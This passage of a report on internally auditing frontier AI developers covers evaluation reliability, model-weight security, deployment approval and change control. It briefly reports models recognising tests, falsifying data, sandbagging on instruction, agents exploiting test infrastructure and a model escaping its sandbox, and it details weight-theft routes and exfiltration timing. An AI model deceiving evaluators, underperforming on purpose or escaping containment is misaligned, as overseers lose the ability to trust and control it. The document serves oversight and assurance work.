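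The model passes if the company's rule is that the score must be under 20%, but fails if the company must show that the true rate is under 20%. The second rule is safer, but with 100 tasks, a model whose true rate is 15% would fail it about three times in four and get safeguards it may not need. The auditors look for the rule in the test plan, and if it isn't there, they report that the control is poorly designed.

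The interval covers only chance, not errors from weak elicitation or a bad grader. It also treats the tasks as independent. If the 100 tasks are really ten tasks with small variations, the true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests.

### Re-running a sample of evaluations

Auditors can also rerun some evaluations. For each major model, the example developer's auditors choose two at random, plus the one whose score came closest to its threshold. They follow the team's written instructions, so they also learn whether anyone else could repeat the test.

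Auditors who rerun an evaluation should not expect identical results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran 12 combinations of model, settings and supporting software ten times each on 500 coding tasks. The gap between the lowest and highest score for each combination was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores still varied when the models' randomness setting was zero. One model solved 34% of the tasks on an average attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts, and only 16% in all five. The exact figures may not apply to other kinds of tasks or to models that are not openly available. Scores on a test with only 100 tasks would normally vary more.

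The auditors first run the original grading program on the stored answers. Any score other than 15 is an error. They then repeat the test with the same tasks, model version and limits. Suppose the second score is 21, with ten tasks changing from failure to success and four changing the other way. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time, so the two scores agree well enough. But the first score is below the threshold and the second is above it, so the repeat test does not support the claim that the model is "below the threshold". The auditors need to record both the agreement between the scores and the failure to confirm the claim. They should set the tolerance for the scores before they start.

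When a test is repeated, a different result on a single task means little. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one test of coding agents five times with the same settings. Of its 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results. If auditors repeat only part of a test, they should pick the tasks at random, because a team that picked stable ones would make its test look more repeatable than it is.

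The computing is fairly cheap. AISI paid about $10 on average for each cyber run with a limit of 50 million tokens, so three repeats of 100 tasks would cost around $3,000. Staff time will probably cost more, especially if nobody has kept the old test environment.

### Models that recognise tests

Some evaluations measure behaviour, such as whether a model cheats or deceives. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which frontier models, when asked, could tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. In the same body of research, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions.

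Awareness of being tested doesn't have a consistent effect on models' behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

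Apollo tested Astra in six simulated settings designed to bring out deception or sabotage. In one of them, according to OpenAI, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning contained references to being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised so often that it was being evaluated and Apollo had so little time for testing.

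OpenAI's own simulation is somewhat more reassuring. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model mentioned being tested. This exclusion would miss any cases in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a model might do badly on purpose. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the model was trying. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed, could often underperform without being detected, and concluded that the company would probably be unable to catch such a model reliably. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without instructions.

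An auditor can check whether the team looked for signs that the model recognized it was being tested, reported how often it found them, and repeated its analysis without the affected runs. The auditor should also check that a caveat like Apollo's reached the people who made the release decision.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. A company can't use such a test to rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI retired two saturated cyber tests before releasing Astra and is considering retiring two biological ones.

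By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of whether its models could work autonomously were saturated. To judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several weaknesses in the survey. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so even if everyone chose it, the true chance could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Staff were also told in the opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including months of public use.

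The two organisations disagreed again over Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low but, unlike Anthropic, found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Internal auditors are unlikely to settle such a dispute, but they can make sure the board knows about it.

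When a team replaces a saturated test, the auditors check whether it chose the new test and threshold before seeing how the model did. They also check that it published the old test's results one last time, as OpenAI did with the biological tests it dropped.

### The sentence that decision-makers read

Directors rarely read logs, and the summaries they read can contain errors even when the data are sound. Anthropic summarized its staff survey by writing that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR pointed out that five of the 16 participants had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, and one never directly answered the question. METR proposed a sentence that reported the 15 answers and the missing one separately, and expected Anthropic to correct its report. An internal auditor with no knowledge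 of AI research could have found this mistake by comparing the sentence with the answers.

Uncertainty can also drop out of a summary between the draft and the final version. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had "not yet" sped up the company's research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but sounded more certain than the evidence warranted.

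Auditors should compare the drafts and ask who requested each change to a number or a caveat. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) includes a useful record of this kind. It discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and that the reviewers made only minor wording changes and an improvement in method.

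Some errors are discovered only after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health test, 19 days after releasing the model because the company had set up the test incorrectly. In such a case, auditors would ask whether the same mistake affected other tests and whether anyone told the people who had relied on the old scores.

A good summary states the conditions of the test. AISI gives an example for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 2.5 million tokens per task, it would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's test. The example developer's auditors recommend replacing "below the threshold" with this:

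> With up to 2 million tokens per task, the model completed 15 of 100 tasks (95% interval: 9% to 23%). With up to 10 million, it completed 19. These results do not show that the model's completion rate is below the 20% threshold.

### What auditors can conclude

With enough evidence, auditors can conclude that the team followed its plan, tested the right version, accounted for every run, and reported numbers that match the logs. They can't conclude that a model which passes the test is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says current tests are insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science.

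The auditors should state this limit in the opinion itself, because directors might otherwise read "the evaluation was reliable" as "the model is not dangerous".

Internal auditors can make outside evaluations more reliable by checking the company's answers to evaluators' questions against its records before it sends them. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading.

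## Auditing the security of model weights

Even if evaluations show that a model needs strong safeguards, a thief who copies its weights can run it without the classifiers. Other safeguards, such as trained refusals, are part of the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version of the model.

A company can't cancel stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password, because the thief can run them on any suitable computers outside the company's systems. Copying leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft. The thief also avoids the expense of training, which is nearly all the expense. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

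Copies of the weights exist in many places. Training clusters save them regularly so that a crash does not destroy the work. There are also copies in backups, on the servers that answer customers' requests, and with researchers who modify or study the model. A company that rents its computing keeps most of these copies in a cloud provider's data centers, and some developers let customers run a model on the customers' own premises.

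### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the security levels the industry now uses to discuss weight security. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five groups of attackers. RAND then defined a security level for each group.

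| Level | Attacks the company should be able to stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Hackers looking for any easy target |
| 3 | Attacks by organised criminals or insiders | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies |
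| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A few states making their greatest effort |

Each level has a list of controls, including those of the levels below. At level 2, for example, the company stores weights only on servers and tracks the copies. Level 3 adds approval by more than one person for sensitive access, and level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

A company that has every control on the level 3 list may still fail to stop a crime syndicate. The lists are minimum requirements based on expert judgment, and RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts agreed fairly well about what ordinary hackers could do but much less about what states could do, and their estimates describe attackers in 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources more dangerous, so a criminal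 group may now be capable of attacks that the experts thought only a state could carry out. Auditors should ask when the security team last revised its assumptions about attackers.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 levels to the techniques behind a model, which are harder to protect because an employee can pass one on in a short conversation. It lists 44 ways to obtain these techniques. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) provides a first set of requirements for the highest level. It contains 43 controls and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staffing because companies have to plan these years ahead.

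### Theft, leaks and copying through outputs

As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites leaks of models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, since RAND also notes that skilled intruders usually go undetected for years.

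In 2026, three security researchers in India used Anthropic's Claude to combine two flaws in OpenAI's systems and reach employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository (Kanchwala, *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, 2026). They spent less than $3,000 on AI use and told OpenAI, which paid them $6,500. Code may contain passwords or instructions that lead to the weights, so auditors should search repositories for both. Attacks can also come from inside the test environment. Axios reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's own AI agents exploited a flaw in its testing infrastructure.

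In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. The new model imitates some of the original's abilities but doesn't contain its weights. In September 2026, US security agencies warned that six companies based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). A month later, the security firm Xint described a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper (Townsend, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, 2026).

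Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, which requires only access through customer accounts. The relevant controls are limits on how much each customer can query the model and checks for groups of accounts that act together. The example developer's auditors test these controls as part of misuse safeguards and limit the weight audit to the weight files.

### What developers promise

Leading developers' security promises are hard to compare because they cover different attackers. Google DeepMind's current framework sets a standard for misuse risks that covers insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. An auditor could test against this standard fairly directly by hiring specialists to act as each type of attacker.

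In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, and listed the groups of attackers it meant. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised the lack of a numerical threshold. An auditor could check the defences against each group, but could not say whether the company was "highly protected" until Anthropic defined that term.

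OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when a model needs sufficient safeguards. An auditor can easily check the timing against dated records, but needs a standard that the company wrote beforehand to test whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Some developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to protect them from theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Code of Practice calls for access controls, encryption, protection against insiders and independent testing. Companies must also prevent a model from copying itself to outside systems. The Code covers unauthorised copying until the developer publishes the model or securely deletes it, so a retired model on a backup disk still needs protection.

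In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as telling the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at that level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. However, Anthropic's own August Risk Report described sophisticated insiders and state attackers using unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could meet that standard. Internal auditors have the access that Anthropic says the outside assessors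 lacked, so they could tell directors which level 3 controls work, even if the company never publishes the findings.

### Choosing the criteria

Suppose the example developer has committed in its framework to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders. That commitment corresponds to RAND's level 3, so the auditors use RAND's list for that level as their main criteria. The developer's figures are illustrative.

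The auditors must also apply the IIA's Cybersecurity Topical Requirement, which covers governance and risk management as well as controls. RAND's list consists mostly of controls, so the auditors also check, for example, whether the board approved the choice of level 3, whether someone is responsible for the risk of weight theft, and whether directors hear about serious weaknesses.

### Finding every copy

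The security team's register lists 46 copies of the company's weights. The auditors search all storage, including the research clusters they found through the cloud bill, for very large files. They compare the files' fingerprints with those of known models. A modified copy has a different fingerprint, so they also ask the owner of each large file that doesn't match what it is.

The auditors find 58 copies of model weights, 12 of which are missing from the register. Seven of the 12 were saved during training and never deleted, three are backups of a retired model, one is on a forgotten research cluster, and the last is a compressed version that a researcher made to fit on a single machine. Unlisted copies are the typical defect, and a serious one, because the security team can't protect a copy it doesn't know about. The auditors finish this inventory first because the later tests have to cover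 all 58 copies.

### Reviewing who can read the weights

Most people who use a model don't need to read its weights, because they can send it prompts through an interface that returns only answers. RAND therefore recommends that at level 3, authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult.

The auditors get the permissions for the newest model directly from the storage systems and find 215 accounts that can read the complete weights. They then compare these accounts with the staff list, the log of who read the files in the past 90 days, and each manager's explanation of why the access is needed.

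| Accounts | Can read the weights | Need to |
|---|---|---|
| Employees and contractors | 168 | 21 |
| Software services, AI agents and emergency use | 38 | 16 |
| People who have left the company | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 215 | 37 |

Of the 168 employees and contractors with access, 107 had not opened the files in 90 days. Another 40 had opened them only for experiments they could have run through the interface. The remaining 21 train the model or prepare it for release. A 90-day log would miss someone who needs the files once a year, so the auditors ask managers about such cases before recommending that anyone lose access. They allow two unused emergency accounts to remain, on condition that any use sets off an alarm.

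The auditors find that one former employee's account read the weights 11 days after the employee left. They tell the incident team the same afternoon rather than waiting for their report. The team finds that an automated job was still running under the employee's name.

Most of the unnecessary access comes from a research group in the login system. People join the group to use a shared calendar and documents, but membership also lets them read the weights. Nobody approved this combination. The chief security officer agrees to separate the two permissions within a month, and the auditors plan to repeat the count themselves afterwards.

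### Approval by two people

The company requires two people to approve any transfer of weights to another system. The auditors start from the network's record of transfers, not from the list of approvals, and find 60 transfers in six months. Six had no approval, and in 11 others the second person approved within ten seconds of receiving the request, which is too little time to read it.

The auditors also check whether one person could bypass the rule. An engineer with two accounts might approve their own request, or an administrator might switch the rule off. The auditors ask an administrator to try both on a test system with a harmless file. The administrator manages to switch the rule off, and nobody receives an alert. The auditors report this as a design defect, since an administrator could bypass the rule even if every other employee followed it.

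### Limits on outbound data

Frontier models are so large that a slow connection gives some protection against theft. If the weights occupy 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days, or nearly six days if the thief first compressed them to a quarter of their size.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) has the same aim for thefts concealed by a model's normal operation. It proposes ways to slow covert copying of the weights so that it takes days or years instead of minutes or hours.

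The auditors check the settings, then try to send a file of random data out by every route. Typically, they find that the developer limits the main connection but not the one used for backups, or limits each transfer but not the total, so that a thief can run a hundred transfers at once. At the example developer, the main connection stops the test file, but the backup connection lets it through at full speed.

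### Hardware and software supply

A thief may reach the weights through a program or device that the company itself installed. RAND's level 3 therefore includes a software inventory and regular searches for unauthorised devices. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer, so small equipment is worth checking.

The auditors choose 30 machines that hold model weights and compare the software on them with the approved list. They ask who reviewed each program, how quickly the company installs security updates, and whether purchasing records account for the hardware. The most common defect will probably be software that a researcher downloaded to meet a deadline. They find the same unapproved file-transfer tool on four of the 30 machines. A separate audit covers breaches that begin at a supplier.

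### Insiders

The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Level 2 does not protect against them, so any employee with access may be able to steal the weights from a company at that level. An outsider may also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired.

The evidence includes background checks, training records, reports of concern and what the company did about them. The auditors look at the 37 necessary accounts first. The example developer checks researchers before giving them access to weights but has never checked the storage administrators, who have more power than the researchers to copy the files and delete the record. The auditors also check that any monitoring of employees is lawful and that staff know about it. RAND's level 3 includes telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights.

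### Logs and attack exercises

To test the alarms, the auditors place a decoy weights file on a research cluster and copy it on a Friday evening. They warn only the chief security officer. An alert appears within a minute, but nobody reads it until Monday morning, 61 hours later.

A 61-hour delay would leave time to stop a theft over the main connection, where even compressed weights would take nearly six days to copy, but a thief using the backup connection would have finished on Friday. The auditors therefore report the missing limit and the unread alert as one major finding. They also check who can delete the company's logs and how long it keeps them, since 30 days of logs are of little use against intruders who stay for years.

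In an attack exercise, the company pays specialists to try to break in. For level 3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code. The team should also play the part of an insider. The auditors read both the team's instructions and its report.

At the example developer, the specialists' February report listed 14 weaknesses but did not cover the research clusters. The security team marked all 14 as fixed. The auditors retest five and find that two can still be exploited. In one case, the team had repaired the machine named in the report but not 20 others with the same fault.

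### Security and the speed of research

To resist attacks by states, Rosen recommends measures such as isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access. Mehta notes that such measures could slow model development. A researcher who waits days for permission may also bypass the controls. At the example developer, the person who made the unregistered compressed copy had waited four days for access to an approved machine.

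Some controls slow research less than others. Removing access for the 107 employees who never opened the files would take almost no time from research. Moving 40 more to the interface would take some, mostly at the beginning. Isolating whole clusters would affect everyone's work every day. The auditors therefore recommend making the access changes immediately and setting a target of answering urgent requests within four hours. They will check both the number of accounts and the waiting time, since a company could improve either one by neglecting the other.

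The board should decide whether to pay for level 4. The auditors can explain which attackers the present controls would not stop, and should not let directors assume that level 3 protects against a determined state attacker.

### What ordinary certificates cover

Many companies show customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate as evidence of good security. A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, either on one date or over a period. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a proper system for managing information security. The company has considerable freedom to choose which systems are covered, and neither assessment tests whether the defences would stop a particular kind of attacker.

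The example developer's certificate covers the main login system, where the certificate auditor correctly found that the company promptly closes the accounts of people who leave. The nine former employees could still read the weights because the research storage has its own accounts, which were outside the certificate's scope. The internal auditors can rely on the certificate for the main login system and spend the perhaps 40 hours this saves on auditing the research storage.

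## Auditing the decision to deploy a model

The example developer's release committee must decide whether customers may use the model that completed 15 of the 100 cyber tasks. The auditors check whether the committee had the evidence that the company's rules require, and whether the company met every condition before it gave customers access. All dates and figures for the developer are illustrative.

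### From evidence to launch

In a sound approval process, staff gather the required evidence, such as evaluation results and safeguard tests, and reviewers who did not produce it look for weaknesses. Anyone who disagrees puts the objection in writing. A named person or committee then decides whether to approve deployment, often with conditions, and someone proves before launch that the company has met them.

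Companies easily lose track of the conditions attached to a deployment approval, because after the meeting the list passes to product staff who want to launch. A condition such as "Improve the classifier before launch" is not usable, because it lacks an owner, a measurable result and a rule for what happens if the result is bad.

Dissent is harder to audit because an objection that never reached the committee won't appear in its minutes. Auditors can compare reviewers' comments with the file the committee received, and ask the reviewers privately whether the file reflects their views. Under Anthropic's current policy, internal feedback on a Risk Report must go to the executives who approve it, then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An auditor there could count the comments at each stage.

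### Four gates

The example developer has a separate gate for each step that exposes a model to more people or more systems.

| Gate | What it allows | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A large training run | Forecast of the model's abilities; security of the cluster |
| Internal use | Use by staff and the company's AI agents | Early tests of ability and behaviour; access limits; working monitoring |
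| Limited access | Use by chosen customers and testers | Safeguard tests; list of approved users |
| General release | Use by any customer | Full evaluations; expert attacks on the safeguards |

Weights need protection from the start of training, so a company that first considers security at release is months late. A model may also be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it, and a review at general release would come too late to prevent an incident in that period. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

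Internal use needs its own gate because a company's staff often give a model access to systems that customers can't reach, including research code and computing clusters. Models that the company never releases also don't reach the later gates. Anthropic points out that a model used extensively inside an AI company might manipulate its successors' training or the evidence about their safety. If that happened, the tests at the later gates would be unreliable.

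The evidence should differ from gate to gate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse for external release. Since 2024, Anthropic has distinguished general access from internal use and access for trusted users. For general access, it required a model's safeguards to withstand intensive attacks by testers, and for the other two it required access controls and monitoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the law should require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

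Limited access tends to grow. The example developer's committee approved an early version of one model for 40 customers. Each customer could invite colleagues and contractors, and three weeks later the auditors count 2,300 accounts. The developer has in effect released the model to the public on evidence meant to support access for only 40 customers.

### Who decides at three developers

At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They tell the board and the Trust promptly afterwards, except in cases that need approval from both bodies. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model, so for many releases an auditor would look for the document recording the officer's own approval.

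The same officer also interprets the policy and receives reports of violations, although staff can report to another executive instead. An internal auditor should look closely at releases where the officer's interpretation of a clause made approval possible. The auditor should also check when the board learned of each decision, since directors can't prevent a launch they hear about afterward.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether to deploy a model, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The most informative records would be of recommendations that leadership rejected. If there are none, auditors should ask whether the group ever softened its advice before sending it. Auditors should also confirm who held each role on the date of the release, because OpenAI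 has promised to revise the framework.

Google DeepMind has been less specific. Its February 2025 framework allowed a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels to become generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. Auditors would want proof that the company chose the governance body before the evidence came in, because otherwise the company could have picked a lenient one.

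### Rebuilding the timeline of one release

To audit a release, auditors put its records in date order. They check that all the evidence the committee relied on predates the approval, and that proof the company met each condition of approval predates the launch.

The example developer's auditors choose the release of the model with the 15 completed tasks.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| May 27, 18:00 | Training ends | Fingerprint of the final weights |
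| June 5, 11:00 | The evaluation team finishes its report | Document history |
| June 7, 16:10 | An engineer warns that the classifier test will finish late | Team chat |
| June 8, 10:00 | The committee approves the release, provided that at most 2 in 1,000 expert attacks get past the classifier | Signed minutes |
| June 10, 09:15 | A product manager marks the classifier test "complete" | Launch checklist |
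| June 10, 17:00 | The first customer uses the model | Request log |
| June 12, 14:20 | The testers report that 5 in 1,000 attacks got through | Test report |
| June 16, 17:00 | Engineers install a repaired classifier | Software log |
| June 17, 12:00 | A repeat test finds that 1 in 1,000 gets through | Test report |

The evaluation report passes because the team finished it three days before the approval, though its wording was misleading. The classifier test fails because its result came 45 hours and 20 minutes after the launch. The committee could approve the release before the test ended, but only if the launch waited for the result. For six days, customers used a model whose classifier let through two and a half times as many attacks as the committee had allowed.

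The product manager had heard on June 10 that the testers had run all their attacks, and didn't realise grading would take two more days. The checklist didn't require a document to support a tick. The engineer's warning would have helped, but the committee's secretary had closed the file for the meeting on June 6 and never forwarded the warning.

The auditors report a major finding. The head of safeguards agrees to change the launch system so that it blocks customer access to a model until someone attaches a result within the limit. The secretary will accept objections until the meeting starts. If the late result had been 1 in 1,000, the auditors would still have reported the lapse, because nobody knew the result when the company launched the model.

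Dates typed on documents are weak evidence, since staff may write minutes weeks after a meeting and give them the meeting's date. The auditors therefore use each file's edit history and the logs of the systems involved, all converted to one time zone. They date the launch from the first customer request, which may come days before the public announcement. Once they have reconstructed the full timeline of one release, they can make the same two comparisons for the year's other five major releases much faster.

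### Short tests, a late model card and a precaution

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. Staff and outside testers said they had only days to assess new models, down from months previously. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

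Both accounts could be true, because an automated test may do in a day what once took a month, so the number of days is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. An internal auditor could find out which tests the team had planned, which it dropped or shortened, and whether managers had fixed the launch date before they knew how long the tests would take. The testers' complaint would be well founded if the team dropped tests to meet the date, whereas OpenAI's answer would be good if the team ran the full plan faster.

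Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Critics said this broke promises of openness, and in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the commitments made in Seoul. Google had said that the first release was experimental and that the card would come with general availability. It also said that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

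A model card can be published late even if the tests were finished on time. Auditors inside Google could check by comparing the dates of the test results with the date the model was first used outside the company. They would also ask who may label a release "experimental" and what evidence that label requires. An experimental model that anyone can sign up for should pass the same review as a general release.

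Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a company can decide when its evidence is inconclusive. According to Anthropic's list of past changes, its policy at the time required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a capability threshold. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards against chemical, biological and similar weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it activated them as a precaution.

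Applying the safeguards as a precaution was more careful than waiting for proof of danger, though it looks somewhat less careful given that an amendment had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier. The precaution also makes the decision easier to audit, because auditors only have to determine whether each promised safeguard was working before the first customer had access, not whether the model had crossed the threshold. The example developer's committee could have taken the same precaution when its cyber result was inconclusive.

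### A 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at improving future models, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). He called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

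An auditor can test this promise with unusual precision, because it sets a period of 14 days and computers record when a model runs. But the auditor first has to settle when the 14 days begin. A model goes through a long first stage of training, called pretraining, and then further training. If the 14 days began after pretraining and the further training took ten days, only four days of waiting would remain once the model was finished. Someone also has to decide which models advance the frontier, and whether the wait covers versions saved shortly before training ended.

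Suppose the example developer adopts the same rule and counts from the end of all training. The wait for the model in the timeline then runs from 18:00 on May 27 to 18:00 on June 10. The auditors list every job the model ran during the wait and find 31 that researchers charged to projects on the next model. The first ran on June 2. Thirty are clear breaches, because the researchers were testing ways to make the next model more capable.

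The remaining job fixed code that filters training data. Amodei lists work on such code among the unremarkable ways AI companies have used models for years, but better data would improve the next model. The auditors can't classify the job fairly unless the company decided beforehand which jobs count as AI research. It is also odd that customers received this model an hour before the wait ended, because a rival could have used it for AI research before the developer's own staff could.

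Full compliance would not show that 14 days is long enough. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competitive and investor pressure. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up as AI research accelerates, would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they give a board some idea of how much a breach of a few days would matter.

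Amodei's other announcements are harder to test. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and Reuters reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. An auditor can check the start date in the cluster's records, but needs a standard for "satisfied" that was written before the January decision. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. The auditor would ask how much they must improve to end the pause, who measures the improvement, and whether limited access continues in the meantime.

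### Checking before launch or afterwards

If the example developer's auditors had looked at the checklist on the afternoon of June 10, they would have seen that the classifier test had no result. They found the gap weeks later, so the finding helped only future releases.

Early checks can draw auditors into the decision they are supposed to review. A committee that knows the auditors have seen the file may treat their silence as approval, and executives may cite it if the release goes wrong. Auditors who suggest a better safeguard or a later date have helped make the decision. They will also be under the same pressure as everyone else to meet the launch date.

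The auditors can limit this danger by checking only facts before a launch. They check that every required document is present and covers the right version, and that there is proof each condition was met. They report any gaps to the committee's chair and give no opinion on whether to launch. The example developer allows 15 hours for this check at each of its six major releases, or 90 hours a year. It spends another 320 hours on reconstructing two releases in full, using auditors who took no part in the pre-launch check.

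Outside assessors who work closely with a developer also risk losing their independence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out protocols for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. An internal audit unit could use cooling-off periods too, for example by keeping an auditor who joined from the safeguards team off release audits for a year.

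The auditors cannot veto a deployment. If they report a missing test an hour before launch and the company deploys the model anyway, the chief audit executive tells the board the same day, while directors can still order the company to withdraw it.

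## Auditing changes to released models and system prompts

Last year the example developer logged 600 smaller changes to models it had already released, such as new wording in a system prompt or a faster way of running a model, and none went to the release committee. No independent team checks these changes, so the auditors have no earlier work to rely on. All the developer's figures are illustrative.

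### Ordinary change control

Software companies manage changes through a process called change control. Suppose an engineer wants to shorten the system prompt of a customer-service product. The engineer files a request explaining why, and someone assesses which products and customers the edit could affect. The engineer tests the edit on a copy of the product, and a colleague who did not write it approves it. The company then releases the edit and records what changed and when. It keeps the old prompt so that it can restore it if something goes wrong, a step called a rollback.

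Auditors can check most of this from dated records, as they do for a release. They can test the rollback by asking the team to restore an old version on a test system and timing how long it takes.

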